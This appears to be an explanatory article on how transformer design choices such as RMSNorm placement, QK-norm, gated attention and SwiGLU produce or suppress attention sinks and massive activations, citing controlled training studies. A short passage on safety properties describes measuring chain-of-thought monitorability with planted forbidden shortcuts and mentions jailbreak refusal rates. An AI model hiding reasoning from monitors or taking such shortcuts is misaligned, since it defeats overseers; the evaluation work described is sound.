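# How architecture choices made for capability affect the safety of AI models

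## The parts of a transformer and the safety properties they can affect

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers to produce a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the layers. Developers choose the architecture before training, deciding which operations a layer performs, in what order, and how many layers there are.

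Developers choose between architectures mostly based on loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), the cost of training and running the model, and the stability of training, since a run that takes weeks can collapse when an internal value grows out of control. These criteria leave out safety properties that the same choices might affect, such as how well the model resists attacks and how much of its internal computation a person can understand.

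Reflection AI's Beam, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), is a fair example of the default architecture choices of late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 52 layers and 501.3 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token.

### The residual stream

Take one token on its way through Beam. A lookup table turns it into a vector $x$ of $d = 5{,}120$ numbers. Researchers call this vector, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two sublayers, attention and then a feed-forward network, and in the standard design both update the stream in the same way:

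$$x_{\text{new}} = x + F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

Here $F$ is the sublayer, and $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales the vector before $F$ is applied. The addition gives the training signal a direct path through a very deep network. It also makes the final vector the sum of the starting vector and everything the sublayers added. The last step multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get the logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so (setting aside the last normalization) each part of the model contributes separately to each score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to divide a prediction among the parts of the model.

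The sum also grows. If every sublayer adds an independent vector of the same size, the stream after $n$ sublayers is $\sqrt{n}$ times that size, which for Beam's 104 sublayers would be about ten times. Beam's developers worried about this growth and about extreme values in the stream, so they shrink the stream a little at each addition:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\;x_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\;h_n$$

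where $h_n$ is the output of the $n$-th sublayer. Under the same assumption of independence, the size now stays constant.

### Normalization

Ba and colleagues introduced LayerNorm in 2016 to stabilize training. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ (the gain) and $\beta$ (the bias) are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm in 2019 as a cheaper version. It leaves out the mean and the bias:

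$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Beam uses RMSNorm throughout. Doubling the residual stream $x$ leaves its output practically unchanged, so a sublayer receives the stream's direction but almost no information about its overall size. This let Beam's developers shrink the stream without disturbing the sublayers that read from it.

Placement matters as well. The original transformer of 2017 applied normalization after each addition. Modern models apply it before each sublayer, an arrangement called pre-norm, because gradients (the signals that tell training how to change each weight) then behave better at the start of training. Beam goes further with "sandwich" normalization, which also normalizes what comes out of a sublayer. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give the formula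 for another open model of the same type:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}_2\big(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}_1(x))\big)$$

Both teams start the gain of the outer normalization at $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In Beam that is about 0.14, so each sublayer initially contributes little to the sum. The aim is again stability, because the outer normalization limits what reaches the stream, however large the values inside a sublayer become.

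### Attention

Attention is the only place where information moves from one token to another. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalized vector of token $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

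The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, which is either an earlier token or $i$ itself. The length of these vectors is $d_h$ (128 in Beam), and $m$ runs over all the tokens up to $i$. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head's output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values. Another matrix combines the outputs of all heads, and the result goes back into the stream.

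The 2017 transformer replaced recurrence with attention. A recurrent network has to process text one token at a time, while attention handles all positions of a training text at once, which makes much better use of parallel hardware. As a side effect, the attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and models tend to develop attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive much of the attention although they carry little information.

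Grouped-query attention, one of three later changes that are now common, saves memory by having query heads share keys and values. A model that is writing text keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. In Beam, 48 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the cache is a sixth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. Sirovatka and colleagues adopted grouped-query attention for Trinity on the grounds that quality stays roughly the same.

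QK-norm applies RMSNorm to queries and keys before the dot product. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a fully auditable training run, uses it to keep the attention scores from growing too large. It also omits the learned gain, so each query and key has length $\sqrt{d_h}$. With $d_h = 128$, no score in the softmax can exceed $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$. Beam's developers tried this strict bound but gave up a little stability by dropping it, because the model performed worse on texts longer than those it had trained on.

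Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1:

$$g = \sigma(Gx + b), \qquad \tilde{o} = g \odot o, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $G$ and $b$ are a learned matrix and bias, $x$ is the normalized input and $\sigma$ (here a function, no longer a standard deviation) is the sigmoid. Reflection's team added the gate because large outliers kept appearing after attention even with QK-norm in place. They set $b$ to $-2.5$ at the start, so every gate begins at about 0.08 and attention is nearly silent until training opens it. Other teams had slightly different reasons. For Sirovatka and colleagues a main one was fewer sudden jumps in the loss, while the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a South Korean model with 688 billion weights, credits the gate with weaker attention sinks and better loss.

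Like Beam, recent models from Meta, StepFun and Liquid AI use gated grouped-query attention with QK-norm, according to *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

### The feed-forward layer

The second sublayer works on each token by itself. In its older form it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The numbers just after the activation function are the neurons. Without that function the two matrices would collapse into one, and the layer could compute nothing beyond a linear map. For a single number $z$ the usual choices are

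$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The three curves almost agree for large positive and large negative inputs and differ around zero: at $z = -1$, ReLU gives 0, GELU about $-0.16$ and SiLU about $-0.27$. ReLU is the cheapest. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed GELU in 2016 after it beat ReLU on tasks in vision, language and speech, and GPT-2 used it.

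As Raschka notes in a survey of model designs since GPT-2, SwiGLU has since taken GELU's place:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The learned matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are both applied to the same vector $x$, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the product of the two results back to the width of the stream. One result controls how much of the other passes through. Shazeer introduced this form in 2020 because it gave lower loss for the same number of weights. He had no theory of why it worked and jokingly credited "divine benevolence". The architecture section of Beam's report lists SwiGLU without giving a reason.

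In 49 of Beam's 52 layers, the feed-forward part is a mixture of experts, with 256 separate SwiGLU networks and a small router that picks 8 of them for each token. This lets the model hold far more weights than it uses to process each token. After the last layer, the model applies one more normalization and then the matrix that produces the logits.

Some current models depart from this plan. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses gated softmax attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a growing cache. A few models also run some of their layers more than once per token (recurrent depth).

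### The safety properties

**Outlier features** are coordinates of the residual stream whose values are far larger than the others across many tokens. They differ from massive activations, which are extreme values at a few coordinates of a few particular tokens and barely change with the input. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers and colleagues, 2022) counts a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. A fixed cut-off works poorly across models whose typical values differ, so others report kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values dominate. For massive activations, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) plots the three largest magnitudes in the stream after each sublayer. Outliers affect safety only through their effects on other things, such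 as quantization (storing weights or activations with fewer bits), so none of these numbers measures harm.

**Adversarial robustness** is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour on inputs designed to make it fail. For an image classifier, researchers usually set a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much an image can change, search for the most damaging change within that limit, and report the model's accuracy on the changed images. For a language model, they try jailbreaks (prompts built to get around the model's refusals) and report how often these succeed. A refusal rate means little on its own, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Reflection therefore reports two figures for Beam: it refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Such scores also depend on the attacker's skill, because a weak attack makes any model look robust.

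**Steerability** concerns a technique for changing a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining. One adds a steering vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is the average activation on prompts that show some behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. To measure steerability, researchers vary $\alpha$, score how much the behaviour changes and on what share of inputs it changes in the right direction, and check what happens to ordinary abilities. A vector that makes a model honest and also incoherent is a poor control.

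**Interpretability** has no single accepted measure. In one test, a person or model describes in writing what a neuron responds to, and a second reader uses only that description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The score is how closely the predictions match the actual activity. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, tend to score badly. In another test, researchers remove or replace part of the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The two tests can disagree because a neuron may be easy to describe but have little effect on the output.

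**Chain-of-thought monitorability** is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. To measure this, researchers set up tasks where they know which runs involve misbehaviour, for instance because they planted a forbidden shortcut. They give the written reasoning to a monitor, usually another model, and count how many bad runs it catches and how many of the other runs it wrongly flags. Architecture can affect monitorability because it limits how much a model can work out between one written token and the next.

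### What counts as evidence

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared the attention code of Qwen3 and Llama in a standard software library and found that QK-norm was essentially the whole difference, with two lines added and two changed. The released models also differ in training data, training procedure and size, so if a tester found that Qwen3 resists jailbreaks better than Llama, any of these differences, rather than QK-norm, could be the reason. Every comparison between finished models has this problem, however many models it includes, because developers who adopt a new part usually change their data and optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) in the same release.

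In the stronger design, researchers train two models that differ only in the part being studied. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026), for example, the models compared at each of several sizes, from 190 million to 7 billion weights, share the same data, number of training tokens, batch size and random seeds. Even so, one variant added weights, and the experimenters had to narrow its feed-forward layers slightly to keep the totals equal. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) uses the same design for tiny bilingual models, with paired seeds so that random variation in the starting weights affects both sides of a comparison alike.

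Developers know how to run such tests, and for capability some do so routinely. Reflection tried every change to Beam's training recipe on a ladder of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active weights. For the unchanged design they fitted a curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$, which predicts the loss $L$ from the training compute $C$, with fitted constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. A changed model that reaches loss $L$ with compute $C$ then has the compute efficiency

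$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L - c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The team divided the compute that the old design would have needed for the same loss by the compute actually spent. They accepted a change if it reliably raised this ratio without hurting stability or scores on downstream tests. The stated rule includes no separate check on safety. The team also found that differences below 5% were indistinguishable from noise and that models with fewer than 0.5 billion active weights gave little signal. Both findings apply to safety experiments as well.

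Published reports are less consistent. Türkoğlu sampled 40 technical reports of open models and found 73 places where the developers presented an element of architecture or training as new. Only 19 of these claims came with a controlled comparison of the model with and without that element. Another 20 had comparisons in which other things also changed, and 34 had no comparison. Language models classified the claims and no human has yet checked the results, so the exact counts may shift. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentioned a second training run or how much results varied between runs. These gaps matter because, as Türkoğlu recounts, Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase in 2021 and found that most did not help there.

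The results of a controlled comparison may not hold beyond the model sizes and data tested, and they may favor the old design if the experimenters tuned the settings only for that design. Most such experiments also use only small models without safety training, so they are much more informative about outliers than about jailbreaks or written reasoning.

An argument from mechanism is weaker still. In such an argument, a researcher uses the formulas, or measurements inside one trained model, to infer that a part should affect some safety property. These arguments help researchers decide what to test, but a model can learn to work around an obstacle during training, and then the expected effect never appears. Sun and colleagues went further by testing their explanation. They traced massive activations through released Llama and Qwen models, hypothesized which parts produced them, and then changed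 the normalization to see whether the activations disappeared.

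## How softmax attention and normalization produce extreme activations

Because softmax weights must add up to 1, an attention head cannot switch off when its function isn't needed. Many heads have narrow functions. One head in Gemma 7B acts on apostrophes, and one in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but not on Wikipedia text. On all other tokens, such a head still adds whatever it picks up to the residual stream. The usual solution is for the head to put nearly all its attention on the first token, which becomes an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites both heads as examples of this.

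The sink is harmless because its value vector is close to zero, so an average consisting almost entirely of that vector is close to zero too. The head only has to give the first token a high enough score. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, the first has score $s$ and the other 999 have score 0. The first token's weight is then

$$a_1 = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 999}$$

and it reaches 0.99 when $e^s = 99 \times 999 \approx 98{,}900$, which gives $s \approx 11.5$. The head's output is 0.99 times the sink's value plus a hundredth of the average of the other values. Longer texts raise the required score slowly: with 100,000 tokens it is 16.1. The strict QK-norm limit of about 11.3 would leave the first of those 100,000 tokens with at most 45% of the attention, unless the head also pushed the other scores below zero.

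Attention sinks are common in both text and image models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. It also describes sinks on separator tokens in BERT, an older text model, and on empty background patches in image models.

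Ran-Milo proved that softmax models can solve a simple version of this kind of task only by attending heavily to the first token when idle. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other position (the idle positions). If a single-layer model kept a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at an idle position, it would have to map their values to nearly zero to produce the right output. But the same map must preserve their contents for the average at the trigger, and it cannot do both. So as the model's error shrinks, the weight on the first token must approach 1 at every idle position. For models with several layers, the proof shows only that at least one layer must behave this way at some idle position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the task exactly with no attention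 on the first token. This is a toy task, with separate coordinates marking the first token and the trigger, but the small models that Ran-Milo trained on it behaved as the theorems predict.

### Why the first token

Since tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, the first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, and the attention sublayer applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. Every later token gets a mixture, and mixtures of differing vectors come out shorter. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, put this into a small model. If each value vector has length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with some shared direction, and the vectors otherwise point at random, the output $o$ of a head with weights $a_i$ satisfies

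$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i a_i^2$$

The sum on the right is 1 for the first token and 0.1 for a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten others. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the attention output likewise falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 about 64 tokens later. The next feed-forward layers can detect and amplify this difference in length, together with the steadier direction of the first token's output.

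The first token in a text develops massive activations almost regardless of which token it is. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, at least 98.4% of tokens developed massive activations there, though they rarely did so later in a text. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them in first position were characters so rare that training had barely changed their vectors. Periods and newlines sometimes become sinks too. In those cases, early heads attend mostly to the token itself, much as a first token can attend only to itself.

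Llama and Mistral both put a special marker at the start of every text, but Mistral 7B's attention sinks depend on it far more. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the share of heads with a sink on the first token stayed at 95.4% from the third layer on in Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 87% to 2% over all layers in Mistral. They attribute the difference to Mistral's attention reaching back only a limited distance, so that during training the first token soon fell out of range and the model came to rely on the marker itself.

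### How the values rise and vanish

In most of the models that Sun and colleagues traced, massive activations appear abruptly. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the fourth of 64 sublayers, which is the feed-forward network of the second layer. In Qwen3 8B, they appear at the 14th of 72. They then persist because later sublayers add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller at the same coordinates. Near the end (sublayer 62 in Llama 2 7B), another sublayer adds values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

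A feed-forward network can produce such values from a normalized input because SwiGLU multiplies two projections of the same vector. For large positive inputs SiLU returns roughly what it receives, and if that holds throughout, each output coordinate is a quadratic function of the input. Sun and colleagues found that at the affected coordinates a single direction dominates this function:

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

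Here $h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a unit vector, and $\lambda_k$ is a large number fixed by the weights. In a model of width 4,096, normalization gives $h$ a length of about 64, so $(s \cdot h)^2$ is about 4,096 times the squared cosine between $s$ and $h$. A token with a cosine of 0.5 gets about $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$, and one with a cosine of 0.05 gets about $10\,\lambda_k$. The affected coordinates share the same $s$, so they jump together in fixed proportions.

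Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They checked six models and found that SiLU stays close to the identity in only one. They also traced the jump to a single input coordinate rather than a direction spread over many. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 for the first token of one test sequence, while every other coordinate of that token stayed below 2. To test whether this coordinate was enough, they fed the network random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They also proved that, as in the earlier account, the output grows with the square of an input coordinate when that coordinate becomes very large. This happens because SiLU reduces negative inputs to nearly zero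 and passes the rest through almost unchanged. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single neuron then produces nearly all of the output.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, add that the normalization just before this feed-forward network also contributes to the extreme activations. In Qwen3 4B, its learned gains enlarge the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward network is still the main source, and the normalization regulates the scale.

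### What normalization makes of a huge value

Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1, and raise one of them to 1,000. Its root mean square, the number RMSNorm divides by, becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000^2 + 4{,}095}{4{,}096}} \approx 15.7$$

RMSNorm (without its gain) therefore shrinks the ordinary coordinates from 1 to about 0.06 and the 1,000 to 63.9, just under the largest possible value of $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$. This almost erases what the token contributed through its other coordinates. Two tokens with the same extreme entry but unrelated signs in their ordinary coordinates have a cosine similarity of about 0.996.

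The next attention layer thus receives nearly the same vector in every text. The vector's key is roughly 63.9 times one column of the key matrix (or a mixture of a few columns, if several coordinates are extreme), so it is nearly constant too. A head can learn queries that match this key whenever nothing else matches better, and it can learn to give the same vector a value near zero. In effect, this gives the model a bias term, a constant that does not depend on the input. Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who named massive activations in 2024, tested this interpretation by giving attention explicit learned biases, and found that the massive activations did not form.

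This explains why a large value is useful, but not why it should reach the thousands. Raising the entry from 1,000 to 2,000 moves its normalized value only from 63.9 to 64.0. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in training, where gradients flow backwards through the same attention weights. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at the value vector of token $s$ is

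$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient arriving at the head's output for token $t$. If a thousand later tokens each put 90% of their attention on the first token, it collects a thousand gradients at nearly full strength. In the models they measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31. RMSNorm weakens a gradient in proportion to the size of its input, so the extreme entry in the example lowers the limit on what passes back by a factor of about 16. On this account massive activations shield the earlier layers from a flood of gradients.

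Chen, Lin and Yao tested the idea by giving the model another way to weaken gradients. They multiplied each value vector $v$ by $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2 + C)$, where $C$ is a learned constant. This weakens the gradients of short value vectors, and the sink's value vector is unusually short. In a model with 0.3 billion weights, the typical gradient ratio at the first token fell from about 40 to 5.6. The massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. Because the multiplication also changes the model's ordinary computation, the team trained a control in which only the gradients changed, and got a similar result. That control makes this the strongest evidence on why the activations grow, although all the trained models were Llama-like and had at most a billion weights.

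McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that the shielding depends on the token's overall size and not on any one coordinate. When they removed the large coordinates one at a time, the gradient multiplied by the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Which coordinates become large seems to be random, since three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had none of their three largest coordinates in common. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, keeps the values smaller. When Sun and colleagues turned it off, the peak in one of their models rose from 3,818 to 12,275.

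### Which normalization changes remove massive activations

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time to isolate its effect. The table gives their results for normalization. The sink ratio is the share of heads that put much of their attention on the first token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so lower is better.

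| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (the usual design) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

With the sandwich normalization of Beam and Trinity, no coordinate of a sublayer's output can exceed 64 times its gain in a model of width 4,096, so one feed-forward network can no longer inject thousands at a stroke. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with

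$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

which treats every coordinate separately. A huge entry then has no power to shrink its neighbours, and the trick from the worked example stops working. Yet this model had the most sinks of the four. It still used the first token as a resting place and found some other way to mark it.

Changing the feed-forward network had much less effect. The largest activation was 3,369 with GELU in place of SwiGLU, 688 with a linear feed-forward layer, and 637 with extra attention layers in place of feed-forward ones, as the values built up over several layers. Sinks appeared in every case. SwiGLU amplifies activations efficiently, but massive activations can form without it.

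Sinks can also fade while massive activations grow. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only on tokens beyond the first 1,024, the sink ratio dropped to 13% and the largest activation rose to 38,470, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words, which matters most in short texts. The result fits poorly with the gradient account, under which fewer sinks should reduce the need for large values. Gated attention removed both sinks and massive activations almost completely, as expected if a sink is a makeshift off switch.

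### Whether the outliers do useful work

Sun and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of pre-norm that a model uses but does not need. By contrast, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Qwen, argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers adjust the scale of activations. They extend this argument to outlier features, which they call residual sinks.

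The worked example already contains the idea. An entry of 1,000 shrinks everything else to 0.06, while an entry of 200 would shrink it to 0.30 and one of 64 to 0.71. By adjusting one coordinate, a layer can set how loudly all the others reach the next sublayer. For this to work as pure volume control, the large coordinate itself should then disappear, and a small learned gain can see to that. If the outlier makes up a fraction $r$ of the vector's length and its gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain $\gamma_{\max}$, then the root mean square of the normalized vector is at most

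$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

which falls as $r$ grows. In a model with 24.6 billion weights and gated attention, coordinate 304 was the outlier feature. Its gain was far below 1 in every layer and as low as 0.004 in one, while most other gains were close to 1. (At that gain, even the 63.9 of the worked example would come out as 0.26.) Such muting would spoil an attention sink, which needs the extreme entry to survive normalization, so the two kinds of outlier probably use the same arithmetic for different ends.

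Qiu and colleagues then removed outliers during training, using models with 2 billion weights trained on 120 billion tokens. The ordinary model ended with a loss of 1.964 and a largest activation of about 6,000. Capping every value in the residual stream at 1,000 caused frequent jumps in the loss and raised the final loss by 0.006. With a cap of 100, training collapsed. With gated attention, training finished even with a cap of 10, though the final loss rose by 0.003. This suggests that the instability came mainly from attention losing its sinks. Another variant multiplied the stream by a learned vector just before each RMSNorm, so that the weights could supply the large numbers. In a gated model, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and slightly improved the loss. The model apparently needs the rescaling but can do it without extreme values in the stream.

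These results agree with Sun and colleagues' on most points. A hard cap removes something the network relies on, while sandwich normalization changes the design so that the network learns to work without it. The two teams' results conflict on DynamicTanh. Sun and colleagues found that it did not hurt performance, but in Qiu and colleagues' experiments it trained successfully only at the lowest learning rate they tried (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights), and the final loss was 2.216. Learning rates may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues trained at 0.0003, below the 0.0005 at which Qiu and colleagues' version trained successfully, and Qiu and colleagues compared that version with an ordinary model trained at 0.0043. DynamicTanh may do little harm at low learning rates and much more at high ones, in which case normalization is useful because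 it allows faster training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why networks need this rescaling.

### Sizes in open models

Researchers noticed extreme coordinates in GPT-2 in 2021, and Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features in larger models a year later. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks and found that a model could keep writing far beyond its training length if its cache kept the first few tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues introduced the usual test for massive activations in 2024, which requires a value to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median of its token. These early studies covered only a few models, mostly of the Llama type.

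In May 2026, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through newer open models. Of the 24 models in their main comparison, 20 passed the 2024 test. The largest value anywhere in the model varied enormously:

| Model | Design | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | mixture of experts | 132 |
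| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | dense | 13,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | dense | 35,328 |
| Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | dense | 696,320 |

Larger models within a family usually have larger peaks, but the peak depends far more on the family than on the model's size. In 22 of the 24 models, the peak was in the residual stream, as the account above predicts. The two mixture-of-experts models in the table had peaks 23 and 14 times lower than dense models of similar size from the same families, but comparing two pairs of finished models cannot show that the experts caused the difference.

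The 2024 test can also be misleading. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails it despite a peak activation of 7,968, because the median for that token is 13.9 and the ratio of peak to median is only about 570. The token's activations are generally large, which is a different condition from having one extreme coordinate in an otherwise ordinary vector.

Published measurements of OpenAI's gpt-oss contradict each other. The model has a learned bias in its softmax that can absorb spare attention, and Qiu and colleagues report that it has no massive activations, as the bias explanation predicts. But Chen, Tian and colleagues found a value of 43,008 in the residual stream of gpt-oss-20b, more than 7,000 times the median for its token. Qiu and colleagues averaged their plots over all layers, but that would hardly hide a value that stays high through much of the network, according to the later measurements.

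## Removing extreme activations with gates, normalization and optimizers

If an attention sink is a makeshift off switch, a head with a real one should not need it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding a gate to attention. The best one is the same as Beam's gate without the bias term:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

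Each row of $Y$ is the attention output for one token, $X$ holds the normalized vectors that entered the layer, and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix.

An idle head that relies on a sink token must score it higher in longer texts, while a gate works equally well at any length. When the gate's input is $-4.6$, its sigmoid returns 0.01, which shrinks the head's output to a hundredth of its size regardless of which tokens the head attended to. The head then doesn't need a token with a recognizable key and a value near zero, so training puts less pressure on the model to create one.

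The team trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights (2.5 billion active per token) and dense models with 1.7 billion, on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. They compared the variants on the mixture-of-experts design, training each on 400 billion tokens. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average over all layers, and 83% in layer 21. With the gate, these shares fell to 4.8% and 4%. The largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

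The gate also improved the model, lowering perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. The 201 million weights it added do not explain the gain, since a control with 400 million weights of extra experts only reached 5.964, while a version with a single gate value per head, which adds 1.6 million weights, reached 5.792. Training also became more stable. When the team doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer dense model, perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate and from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. Adding sandwich normalization to the ungated model brought perplexity at the higher rate down to 7.41, almost the same as the 7.42 it had reached at the original rate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that smaller activations help because they cause smaller rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic.

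The largest gain came on long texts. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the gated and ungated models scored almost the same at that length on RULER, a long-context benchmark (79.8 and 79.5). Qiu and colleagues then stretched the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without more training. At the full length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Scores at 32,000 tokens also fell, to 72.9 for the gated model and 37.9 for the ungated one. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that sinks are harmless at lengths the model has trained on but fragile when its position encoding changes, though they have no rigorous explanation.

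### Which gates remove sinks

The weaker variants show that sinks and massive activations can be reduced separately:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each coordinate of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
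| On the value vectors, before attention | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned constant, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

With the shared gate, the largest activation fell by 73%, but the first token kept 30.1% of the attention. Heads have different functions, so at any given token some need to be off while others are on, and a shared gate cannot control them separately. The gate on value vectors depends on the token being attended to, not the token attending to it, so it cannot turn off a head for just one attending token. Qiu and colleagues describe these two gates as leaving the sink in place, although the first token's share did fall by about a third. The last gate in the table can never close more than halfway, and it left the sink almost unchanged. It still improved perplexity, so part of the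 benefit of gating is unrelated to sinks. The team attributes that part to the non-linear step that a gate inserts between two matrices that would otherwise act as one.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test in their Llama-style models and varied what the gate could depend on. Their sink ratio counts attention heads, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those above.

| What the gate depends on | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
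|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current representation, one gate per coordinate | 4.5% | 202 |
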